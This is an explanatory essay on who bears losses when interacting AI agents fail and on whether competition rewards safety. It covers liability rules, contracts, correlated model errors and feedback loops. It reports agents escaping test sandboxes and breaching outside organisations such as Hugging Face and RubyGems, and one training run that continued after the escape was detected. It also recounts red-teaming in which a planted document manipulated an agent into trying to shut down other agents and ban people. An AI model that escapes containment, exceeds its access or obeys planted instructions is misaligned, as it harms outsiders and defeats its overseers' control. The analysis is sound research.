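# Who bears the risk when interacting AI systems fail, and whether competition makes them safer

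## Failures between AI systems and the terms for discussing them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages with little supervision. Companies have begun to put agents on both sides of the same transaction, so that one firm's software deals with another's and no person reads the exchange. Such a deal can end in an ordinary contract dispute between the two firms. It can also harm someone outside the deal because of how the systems interacted, with no fault in any single system. This raises the questions of who bears the loss and whether competition among the firms involved makes such losses rarer or more common.

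Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, called the risks of interacting agents under-studied and pointed out that developers test their systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, both cited by Srinivasan in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, already let agents from different companies work together.

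### Thirty lorries

The following case is fictional, and tidier than the real incidents of 2026.

A maker of ready meals runs a purchasing agent with instructions to keep ten days' supply of plastic trays in stock and to buy ahead when trays look scarce. A tray supplier runs a sales agent that is instructed to answer enquiries at once, discount repeat orders and dispatch the same night. Both firms trade on an online marketplace, whose ranking agent moves popular listings to the top and marks them "selling fast".

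One evening the purchasing agent orders two lorry-loads of trays, a normal week's supply. The ranking agent responds to the sale by moving the listing up and adding the mark. The purchasing agent treats the mark as a sign of shortage and buys ahead, as instructed. The sales agent applies the repeat discount, so the next order is at a lower price, and each new sale keeps the mark in place. The buyer's spending limit applies only to single orders, and none of them exceeds it. By morning thirty lorries are heading for an industrial estate with one access road, and they block the road for a day. A flower wholesaler on the same estate cannot get its refrigerated vans out and loses stock worth $90,000. The ready-meal maker returns the surplus trays under the supplier's usual terms and loses almost nothing. The wholesaler has no contract with the buyer, the supplier or the marketplace.

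Nothing malfunctioned here. Removing any one of the three agents, or changing any one of their instructions, would stop the loop, so each agent is a cause of the loss but none is a sufficient cause. This is a *joint failure*, a harm produced by the interaction of two or more AI systems with different developers or operators. A joint failure can also start with an outright error. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information and media regulator, IMDA, gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps in a supply chain to reorder far too much. In either case, much of the damage comes from repetition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

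The sales agent's haste is plausible, judging by *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulated market where assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents answered for competing businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Every model tested tended to accept the first proposal to arrive, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Raising the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3% when GPT-4o did the shopping and by 65.4% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. These are 2025 models choosing among made-up restaurants and contractors, and newer ones may choose better. But a supplier facing buyers like these would have good reason to tell its agent to answer at once.

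In Srinivasan's own example, Agent A, built by one company, hands part of a task to Agent B, built by another, which calls Agent C from a third, and the combination causes harm. This is a chain of delegation with a coordinating agent at the top, whereas the three agents in the tray case trade with one another and nobody coordinates them. Both count as joint failures, but a rule that places first responsibility on whoever built the coordinating agent would have no obvious target in the tray case.

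### The parties, and what each can see

IMDA describes a simplified chain of six roles: model developers, platform providers, system providers, tooling providers, deployers and end users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly divides responsibility among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Both lists cover parties who might be at fault, but working out who bears the losses requires adding the counterparty and the bystander. In the table, "operator" means IMDA's deployer, and also the system provider where one firm fills both roles.

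| Party | In the tray case | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the AI model | The companies behind the three models | Training, built-in limits, terms of use | Its own tests and perhaps records of use; not the other firms' agents |
| Operator: puts an agent to work and sets its task and permissions | Ready-meal maker, supplier, marketplace | Instructions, spending limits, points where a person must approve | Its own agent's records and the messages that reach it |
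| User: gives the agent its day-to-day requests | The ready-meal maker's stock manager | Requests and approvals | Whatever summary the agent provides |
| Tool or platform provider: supplies what agents act through | The marketplace; the seller of the stock-counting software | Access, rate limits, order of listings | Traffic on its own service |
| Counterparty: the other side of a deal | The supplier, from the buyer's side | Its own offers and acceptances | Orders and messages, not the reasons behind them |
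| Bystander: has no contract with any of the firms running the systems | The flower wholesaler | Nothing in the chain | Lorries |

One firm can hold several roles. The marketplace runs its own agent and also provides the place where the buyer's and supplier's agents meet. The buyer and the supplier could each see all thirty lorry-loads in their own records, but only the marketplace could see that this one buyer's orders were keeping the "selling fast" mark in place. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper about tracing blame through AI systems, treats a platform's decision to let agents interact without restriction as a safety decision that a court can examine, as it would a developer's choice to leave out content filters. The paper discusses sites where thousands of agents swap messages, but a marketplace that sets no limit on repeat orders has made much the same choice.

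IMDA warns that an outside company's agent is hard for an operator to observe, and testing gets harder when agents work across organisations because neither side can look inside the other's system. The ready-meal maker could have tested its purchasing agent against ordinary listings for a month without encountering the loop. In a chain of delegation, an operator may not even know which agents acted on its behalf.

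The counterparty differs from the bystander in having a contract. The buyer obtained a returns clause before anything went wrong, and could have asked for more protection or gone to another supplier, whereas the wholesaler had no occasion to ask for anything. A contract divides risk between the firms that sign it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that, unless the contract addresses harm to outsiders, any remedy they have must come from the general law.

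### Costs, precautions and liability

Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it an *externality*. The wholesaler's $90,000 loss is one, and such costs are easy to overlook. Bansal and colleagues scored their simulated market by adding up, across all purchases, the value to the customer if the order met every requirement, minus the price. This is a reasonable way to measure whether shopping agents serve shoppers, but it omits losses to third parties, such as a neighbour whose flowers are ruined.

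*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that use online accounts for their owners, puts the missing cost into the sum. It writes the cost to the platform and to third parties as

$$K(i_A) = \frac{\rho_0}{1 + \rho_1 i_A}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the cost with no investment on the agent's side, $i_A$ is the amount of that investment, and $\rho_1$ measures how well it reduces risk. More investment lowers the cost, but each further unit lowers it by less than the one before. The model then subtracts $K$ from the value that the user, the agent's provider and the platform create together. The total therefore counts the outsiders' loss, although nothing yet obliges the three to care about it.

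A *safeguard* is any costly step that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. The marketplace could have capped the number of loads going to one address in a night, the buyer could have required a manager's approval for a third order, and the supplier could have held back unusual volumes until morning. Any one of these would have been enough. Each costs the firm that uses it staff time or lost sales, and simple arithmetic can show how much a firm will underspend on safeguards if it ignores harm to outsiders.

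A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Suppose a safeguard costs whichever firm installs it $500 a year, and none of the three firms bears the wholesaler's loss. "Nobody installs one" is then a Nash equilibrium, even though $500 would have saved $90,000. If the law instead charged each firm a third of the loss, and roads were blocked often enough, all three would want a safeguard, but each would still prefer that one of the others pay for it.

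The law can move the loss in several ways. Under *negligence*, a party is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. Where there is no contract, this rule often decides who bears accidental loss in English law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or ought reasonably to have expected it, neither may be liable. Negligence may therefore do little for the wholesaler in the tray case, because all three operators could show sensible instructions and clean test results.

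*Strict liability* makes a party pay for harm it caused, whatever care it took. The wholesaler would no longer have to identify a careless decision, but it would still have to prove causation, and the evidence for that is in the records of three other companies.

Once more than one party is liable, whether for negligence or under strict liability, a court must also settle how much the victim can collect from each. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. If a court split the wholesaler's $90,000 loss equally among the three firms, the wholesaler could claim $30,000 from each, and would recover only $60,000 if the supplier had gone bankrupt. Under *joint and several liability*, the wholesaler could collect the full $90,000 from the marketplace, which would then have to seek the other two shares itself and would bear the bankrupt supplier's $30,000. *Acting with AI* (2026),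 a paper on tort law (the law of civil wrongs outside contract), argues that debate about AI mostly overlooks these long-established rules and looks for a single culprit, either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system.

### Two kinds of competition

People who say that competition makes AI more dangerous, or safer, may be talking about either of two contests.

One form of competition is among developers, who build and sell models. They win customers by having a more capable model or releasing it sooner, and safety work such as pre-release testing takes time and money away from that effort. This competition becomes a *race* when being first is worth so much that firms give up safety for speed. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described many companies as racing to build agents, though companies can hurry without being in a race in this stricter sense.

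The other contest is among systems already in use. Sales agents compete for orders, recommendation systems compete for attention, and rival campaigns can use persuasion systems to compete for votes. Which system wins depends on how the other side chooses. In the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, agents won by replying quickly. Hammond and colleagues warn that anyone who deploys an agent able to exploit the weaknesses of others could also gain large financial or political advantages.

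Competition among developers and competition among deployed systems can each occur without the other, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. If a single developer with no rivals had trained all three models in the tray case, the supplier would still have wanted the fastest sales agent on the marketplace, and the lorries would still have come. Developers could also race one another to release models that people use only for private research, where no deployed systems compete. An agreement among developers to slow down would not change the competition between sales agents, and better marketplace rules would not delay model releases.

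Operators' incentives can affect developers' incentives because operators are the developers' customers. If operators make more money from agents that close deals quickly, developers have a reason to train agents to do so. Operators who have to pay for blocked roads may start to ask which model blocks fewer of them.

### Why the two questions belong together

Suppose one marketplace caps repeat deliveries and another does not. As long as outsiders bear the loss from blocked roads, the cap only reduces its owner's sales, and sellers move to the uncapped site. If each marketplace has to pay for the roads its deliveries block, the uncapped site must raise its fees or accept lower profits, and the capped site can undercut it. Competition is equally strong in both cases, but who bears the loss determines which marketplace it favours.

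The claim to be tested is that who pays for failures shapes what competition rewards. It could prove false for ordinary reasons. Victims may be unable to show whose system harmed them, so the firm responsible never pays. A firm may owe more in damages than it can pay. Being first to market may be so profitable that a developer would willingly pay every claim against it. Competition might also reward safety without legal pressure when the customer bears the harm. Without the returns clause, for example, the ready-meal maker would have had to pay for thirty lorry-loads of trays, which would have given it a strong interest in a better purchasing agent.

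A direct test would hold a market fixed and change only the rule about who pays. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulation that lets experimenters change the marketplace's rules while keeping everything else constant. In each round, seller agents privately choose a product's true quality, the quality they advertise and whether to attach a guarantee. Buyer agents see the advertisement, the price, the guarantee and the seller's reputation, but learn the true quality only after they have paid. However, the victims in this simulation are buyers, who can take their next order elsewhere if they are cheated. The flower wholesaler has no order to move, so testing the claim for its situation would require adding a party that buys nothing but is still harmed.

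## Who paid in the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI developers found that agents they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. The resulting losses were real, unlike the flower wholesaler's, and the affected organisations had no say in how the developers ran their tests. OpenAI's agents caused the best-documented cases. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to the Polish GeekWeek report *Kryzys bezpieczeństwa w OpenAI. Autonomiczne agenty wymknęły się spod kontroli*.

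### How to find where a loss rests

The party that first suffers a loss bears it unless something shifts it to someone else. The steps below trace the loss from that first party. Each step should end with an amount or the word "unknown", because readers easily mistake a blank for a zero.

1. List everyone who lost money, time or data before anyone paid anyone else. Hours spent on repairs count, even when volunteers gave them.
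2. Check whether a contract had already assigned the loss, as the returns clause did for the surplus trays.
3. Check whether an insurer covered any of it.
4. Look for money from the firm responsible, whether the firm volunteered it or agreed to it in a settlement.
5. Look for a court judgment or an order from a public body, and check who receives the money. A fine usually goes to the state.
6. Work out each party's final share.

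For the last step, let $L_i$ be the loss that first fell on party $i$, $P_i$ what it paid to others because of the incident, and $C_i$ what it collected from them. Its final share is

$$R_i = L_i + P_i - C_i$$

Every payment one party makes is received by another, so the final shares must add up to the original loss, excluding lawyers' fees. If they do not, a party has been left out. For example, if the flower wholesaler's insurer pays $70,000 of the $90,000 loss, the insurer bears $70,000, the wholesaler bears $20,000, and the three firms whose agents blocked the road still bear nothing.

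A demand for money doesn't change anyone's share until someone pays it. Money that a firm spends investigating its own agents counts toward that firm's $L_i$. This spending makes the failure more expensive for the firm but leaves no victim better off.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later said in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

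The first loss was Hugging Face's working time. The company caught the intrusion with its own AI system, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, and OpenAI realised only several days later that its agents were behind it. Hugging Face then had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Commercial AI tools would not process the attack code because they could not tell an investigation from an attack. Jacobs (2026) reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open model they could run on the company's own machines. No public figure for the cost of this work had appeared by mid-November.

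The agents also accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers, whose names suggested a connection with the kind of test the agents were trying to pass. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data, which Xinhua also reported, presumably refers to OpenAI's own customers. The agents also used computing space belonging to a customer of Modal, a hosting company. Modal's technology chief said that the company's platform was not compromised and that the customer had left the space open to anyone on the internet, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If that is right, the customer was a victim whose own carelessness contributed to the harm, and a court might make it bear part of the loss.

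Hugging Face had a contract with OpenAI, so it was not strictly a bystander. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Terms of service commonly forbid unauthorised access, so Hugging Face might have a claim for breach of contract as well as any claim under the general law. It has not pursued either. The Indian Express reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue but that he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them.

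In late July, Delangue called on OpenAI to publish the full traces of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that developers and researchers could build defences. The computing power was meant for a whole community of researchers, so providing it would have repaid little of what Hugging Face itself had spent. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote.

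It is also unknown whether an insurer covered any of Hugging Face's costs. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that experts at a congressional panel in October thought AI risks were hard to price, partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

The largest public cost figure is for OpenAI's own search for other incidents. According to GeekWeek, the company is searching more than 50 petabytes of records, at over $500,000 a day in computing alone, and expects the work to take at least several months. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) gives the same daily figure. Ninety days at that rate would cost $45 million. None of this money goes to Hugging Face, but the failure still cost OpenAI money it could have saved by isolating its tests properly. GeekWeek adds that the daily cost is a small fraction of OpenAI's daily revenue and that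 the review may help the company limit later claims for damages.

### Breaches during evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Developers other than OpenAI had similar incidents. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that its Claude models had breached three companies since April, and Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Cross reported that a Google Gemini model had also broken out of a test environment and reached real systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* mentions a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September.

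Meta blamed Irregular, an independent firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations for it, saying the firm had misconfigured the test and mistakenly given the model internet access. Irregular did not immediately respond to The Indian Express, so this is only Meta's version. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* attributes escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to misconfiguration by Irregular. That claim needs better support in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when a task was hard.

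The procedure reveals little about who paid in these cases. The breached companies presumably paid for their own repairs, but The Indian Express does not name them, and no figure for their costs or for any payment to them has surfaced. The newspaper says that companies, their workers, their customers and their shareholders could sue over such breaches, but it mentions no suit over these ones. The companies may have settled privately. Because the companies are unnamed, their customers cannot know that they have anything to claim for.

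Because Irregular was involved, a breached company could sue Meta, Irregular or both, and the two could then claim against each other. One expert compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. The contract between Meta and Irregular would largely determine who pays in the end, but that would matter to the breached company only if one of the two ran out of money.

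### RubyGems and the Australian Medicare system

RubyGems, run by the nonprofit Ruby Central, is a free service that programmers use to share code written in the language Ruby. From 11 May 2026 a flood of malicious packages forced the service to stop new registrations for four days, and its security team removed more than 500 packages, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*. After registrations reopened, another 88 packages arrived, the last on 18 June.

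Ruby Central and the RubyGems maintainers had to clean up after the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, quotes a member of the security team who wrote on 12 May that the team had already been working on it for hours. Programmers who wanted to register that week also lost some time. Ruby Central said that an attempt to steal users' access keys had failed. If that is correct, those users avoided a much larger loss. No cost figure is public.

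For four months, nobody at RubyGems could have sought payment for the attack because nobody there knew who was responsible. On 11 September the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit research group, attributed it to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems and described their tasks as benign. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community. Willison thought that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face intrusion, or had found it and kept quiet, and he considered both possibilities bad. OpenAI has announced no payment to Ruby Central, and as of mid-November there were no reports that Ruby Central had sued.

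Much less is public about the Australian case. GeekWeek reported that OpenAI's agents had breached systems of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and that ministers were furious, largely because of the cold and dismissive tone of OpenAI's letter to officials. The letter alone does not establish that the agents read any patient's records, because OpenAI's criteria for notifying an organisation also covered cases in which a model might have bypassed a security control or slowed a website without reaching anything confidential. The cost of the response falls first on the Australian government, and therefore on taxpayers. It remains unclear how much the response cost, whether OpenAI has offered to pay for it, and whether anyone in Australia has sued.

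### What the lawsuits could move

Three lawsuits over these incidents had reached American courts by mid-November 2026, and none of the plaintiffs was an organisation the agents had broken into.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September. It claims that it suffered a loss itself because it had to divert staff from normal work to explain the Hugging Face incident to regulators and the public. It wants a court order that bars OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and forces changes in how the company develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

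Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Australian incidents in his request for a temporary injunction. The injunction would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. It could prevent future losses but would not compensate anyone for the earlier ones.

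California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is the one that seeks money. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the practices in question. The state also asks for restitution and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has yet tested the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

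Very little of this money would reach the victims. Restitution returns only money or property that a defendant improperly obtained, so it would not cover the hours that Ruby Central's team spent deleting packages. Civil penalties go to public funds and could be small. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, which is less than the cost of one day of OpenAI's search through its records. A court could also count another way, such as by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. The profits are even harder to estimate, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model with no paying customers. The state would probably have to tie the profits to what OpenAI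 told the public about safety.

OpenAI's incentives, however, depend little on who receives the money. A large penalty paid to California would give OpenAI and its rivals a reason to isolate their tests better, but it would not reimburse Ruby Central. A penalty can therefore deter failures without compensating those harmed, and the claim that competition rewards safety when firms pay for their failures depends only on deterrence.

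Both depend on somebody finding out. When California sued, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, so more than 50 had no public record. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that the 80 losses of control should not be counted as successful attacks, and some may not have harmed any outsider. Any outsider who was harmed depends on OpenAI to tell them.

### What developers' contracts do with the loss

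In all the cases so far, the developer was running its own agents or having them tested, so no business customer could share the cost. Most agents at work in the economy do have such a customer, called the operator, which has signed the developer's terms. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest agent developers, which make the operator "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The firm contrasts these terms with a US Senate bill that would make both developers and operators liable when their agents hack something.

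The effect of those two words depends on the clauses around them. Three other clauses, all common in business software contracts, help determine how much risk an operator bears. A *disclaimer* states that the supplier does not promise the product will work correctly. A *liability cap* limits what the customer can recover from the supplier, often to the fees for a certain period. An *indemnity* is a promise by one side to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other, and either side can make it.

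Suppose the ready-meal maker pays its model's developer $12,000 a year under terms that contain all of these, with liability capped at one year's fees and an indemnity in the developer's favour. The surplus trays turn out not to be returnable, and the ready-meal maker is left with a $200,000 bill that it blames on the model. The disclaimer and the "solely responsible" clause may defeat its claim outright. If they do not, the cap still limits its recovery to $12,000, and it bears the other $188,000.

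The flower wholesaler, by contrast, signed nothing, and a contract binds only those who agree to it. The wholesaler can therefore sue the developer for the full $90,000, and neither the cap nor the disclaimer limits what a court may award. It still has to show that the developer is liable under the general law, which is the hard part.

Once the developer has paid the wholesaler the $90,000, it can use the indemnity in its contract to demand the same sum from its customer, the ready-meal maker. It can recover only what the customer is able to pay, so if the ready-meal maker has only $25,000 left, the developer bears the remaining $65,000. Without an indemnity, a clause that merely calls the customer "solely responsible" may protect the developer only against the customer's own claims. The general law would then determine how the two divide an outsider's claim.

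Terms like these shift the loss towards the operator, who controls the agent's instructions and permissions, and away from the developer, who controls its training. This makes sense when the operator was reckless with permissions, but less sense when the fault lies in the model, which the operator cannot inspect or retrain.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* recounts a case from Australia in which a man told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed somebody else to make room. The person who lost the place was a bystander, with no part in any agreement between the man and the company behind his agent. Nobody is likely to sue over one fitness class, but thousands of losses that size could add up to a serious sum without producing a single claim.

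### One developer's agents, or several

None of these incidents counts as a joint failure between different parties' AI systems. Seven hundred agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI had built and was running all of them. The agents at RubyGems and Medicare were also OpenAI's. Each evaluation breach involved one developer's model, though Irregular may share the blame for the one involving Meta's model because of how it set up a test. In the fitness-class case, one man's agent beat a booking system.

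Other companies' AI played a minor part in these incidents. Hugging Face's own system detected the July attack and did not help to cause it. The commercial tools that would not examine the attack code may have slowed the investigation and so raised its cost, though nobody has reported by how much. California alleges in its complaint that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped its isolated environment and reached an external chatbot, and that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems had detected the problem. If another company operated the chatbot, two companies' AI systems did interact, but IBTimes UK mentions no harm to anyone outside OpenAI.

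The incidents of 2026 are therefore the simpler cases, in which one company's agents did the damage and that company often admitted it. Even so, no payment to a victim had become public by mid-November. This is weak evidence about what courts will do, since lawsuits take years, settlements can be secret, and Hugging Face chose not to sue. It is better evidence that victims bear the loss unless someone acts to shift it. Ruby Central waited four months to learn the name of one company, and that company held the relevant records. After a joint failure, a victim may have to identify several companies, each holding only its own part of the record.

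## Working out the harm that operators do not count

A company that runs all the agents involved in a failure might have found the danger by testing them more carefully, but when the agents belong to several operators, they can harm outsiders in ways that no operator would find by testing its own agent. Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into three types: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents cooperate where people want them to compete. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines possible damage to society as a whole through two imagined cases, an electricity grid with trading agents and a social welfare system. Imagined cases can show that a harm is possible, but an operator deciding whether to pay for a safeguard also needs to know how likely the harm is, and there is much less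 evidence on that.

### Errors passed along a chain

Suppose an exporter's AI agent reads a shipping document and records 9,000 kilograms of cargo as 9,000 pounds, less than half the true weight. It sends the figure to a haulier's agent, which plans a route over a village bridge that could have carried the lighter load. The bridge cracks, and the village loses its only road for a month.

The exporter knew that its agent misread about one document in 200. It accepted this because its own staff weighed the goods again before invoicing. The haulier tested its agent on correct weights, and in those tests the agent planned correct routes. Both firms' test results were accurate, but the haulier had nobody to weigh the goods again, and the exporter had no reason to know that. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors which are acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents, and in this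 case the villagers bear the resulting harm.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of problems spreading from one agent to another. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

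In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and it emailed an agent called Flux to try to do so. Ash also removed people from the server after the researcher listed them as banned. It passed the link to a third agent, Jarvis, although nobody had told it to. If Jarvis had belonged to another company, that company could have inspected the document when the link arrived and found nothing wrong, and the researcher could have changed it the next day.

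Another case came closer to harming an outsider. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named man was planning violence and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking the researchers about the message. The emergency was invented, but a real person accused this way would have been a bystander with no way to learn who had received the accusation.

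Some agents also stopped trouble from spreading. A researcher wanted one agent to broadcast a message that contained a hidden instruction. The agent decoded the instruction, recognised an attempt to extract data from other agents, and refused to post the message. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two worked out a shared safety policy.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. Their participants were deliberately hostile, the software was at an early stage, and one research group ran all the agents. The cases therefore show how joint failures could arise, but none of them involved a failure between companies.

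### Many systems failing alike

Ten employers in one town use agents to screen job applicants, and each agent wrongly rejects 5% of suitable people. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use one model that judges each applicant the same way, the chance is 5%, so one suitable applicant in twenty cannot get an interview with any of the ten.

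Each employer's own test would show a 5% error rate whether or not the agents err together. The difference appears only when someone compares rejections across employers, which no employer has much reason to do. The applicant, who bears the loss, sees only ten separate refusals.

The same problem weakens a common safeguard, which is to have a second system check the first. If each of two systems fails with probability $p$, the probability that both fail is

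$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With $p$ at 10%, both fail 1% of the time when $\rho$ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. In the last case the second system adds nothing.

Buying the second system from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two. More accurate models also tended to match more often when both were wrong, so better models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

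*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models share errors. When the 15 models it tested got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model reached 90.5%. The vote gave weak and strong models equal weight, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

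*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data barely changed the figure. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is unavoidable when events are hard to predict, because two forecasters who both give a 50% chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens.

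These figures for questions with known answers are high, but an operator cannot use them in the formula for its own deployment, because two models might share most of their mistakes about law and few about freight. The operator would need to measure the overlap on its own tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a suitable measure: the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 100 tasks, giving the same wrong answer on 6 and sharing no other failures. At least one fails on 14 tasks, so the measure is 6/14, or 43%. Either firm could calculate this in an afternoon if the other shared its results.

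### Agents that react faster than people can

A feedback loop can grow even when neither agent in it behaves oddly. Suppose one agent raises its order by $1.50 for every extra dollar of demand it detects, and another firm's agent responds to each extra dollar of orders by signalling 80 cents of further demand. Each round multiplies the disturbance by $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$. After 60 rounds, it is about 56,000 times its original size. If a round takes ten seconds, that happens in ten minutes, and a manager who checks the account every hour will be too late.

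Neither operator would find the problem by testing its own agent. The first operator tests its agent against a fixed level of demand and sees one modest increase, then no further change. The second sees its agent shrink every disturbance it receives. The danger depends on the product of the two responses, and neither operator knows how strongly the other's agent responds. If the first agent responded with $1.20 instead, the product would be 0.96 and the disturbance would die out. The purchasing and ranking agents in the tray case formed a loop of this kind, with a mark on a listing instead of a number.

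Such a loop occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. The Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within twenty. According to a joint account by staff of the two US market regulators, a fund manager had started a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts on a share index, at a pace equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's automatic controls halted trading for five seconds.

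Investors who had no part in those futures trades lost money when their standing sell orders went through at prices far below those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the earlier level, but sales at half price stood. People still dispute the causes, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash through fake orders. The programs were also much simpler than today's agents. Still, the crash shows that a loop between separately owned programs can hurt outsiders before anyone understands what is happening, and that a very short pause by the platform can help.

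Darius and colleagues imagine a similar pattern in an electricity market, where trading agents follow one another's moves and make prices swing. Households would pay for those swings, and could also lose power if the grid depends on such agents.

Even a slow loop can continue after people stop paying attention to it. Shapira and colleagues report that a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, so it cost very little. Earlier, the agents' owner had seen a similar exchange, assumed it was endless and shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Human supervision therefore failed twice, first by stopping a harmless exchange and then by letting a real loop run for more than a week.

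### Pricing agents that settle on high prices

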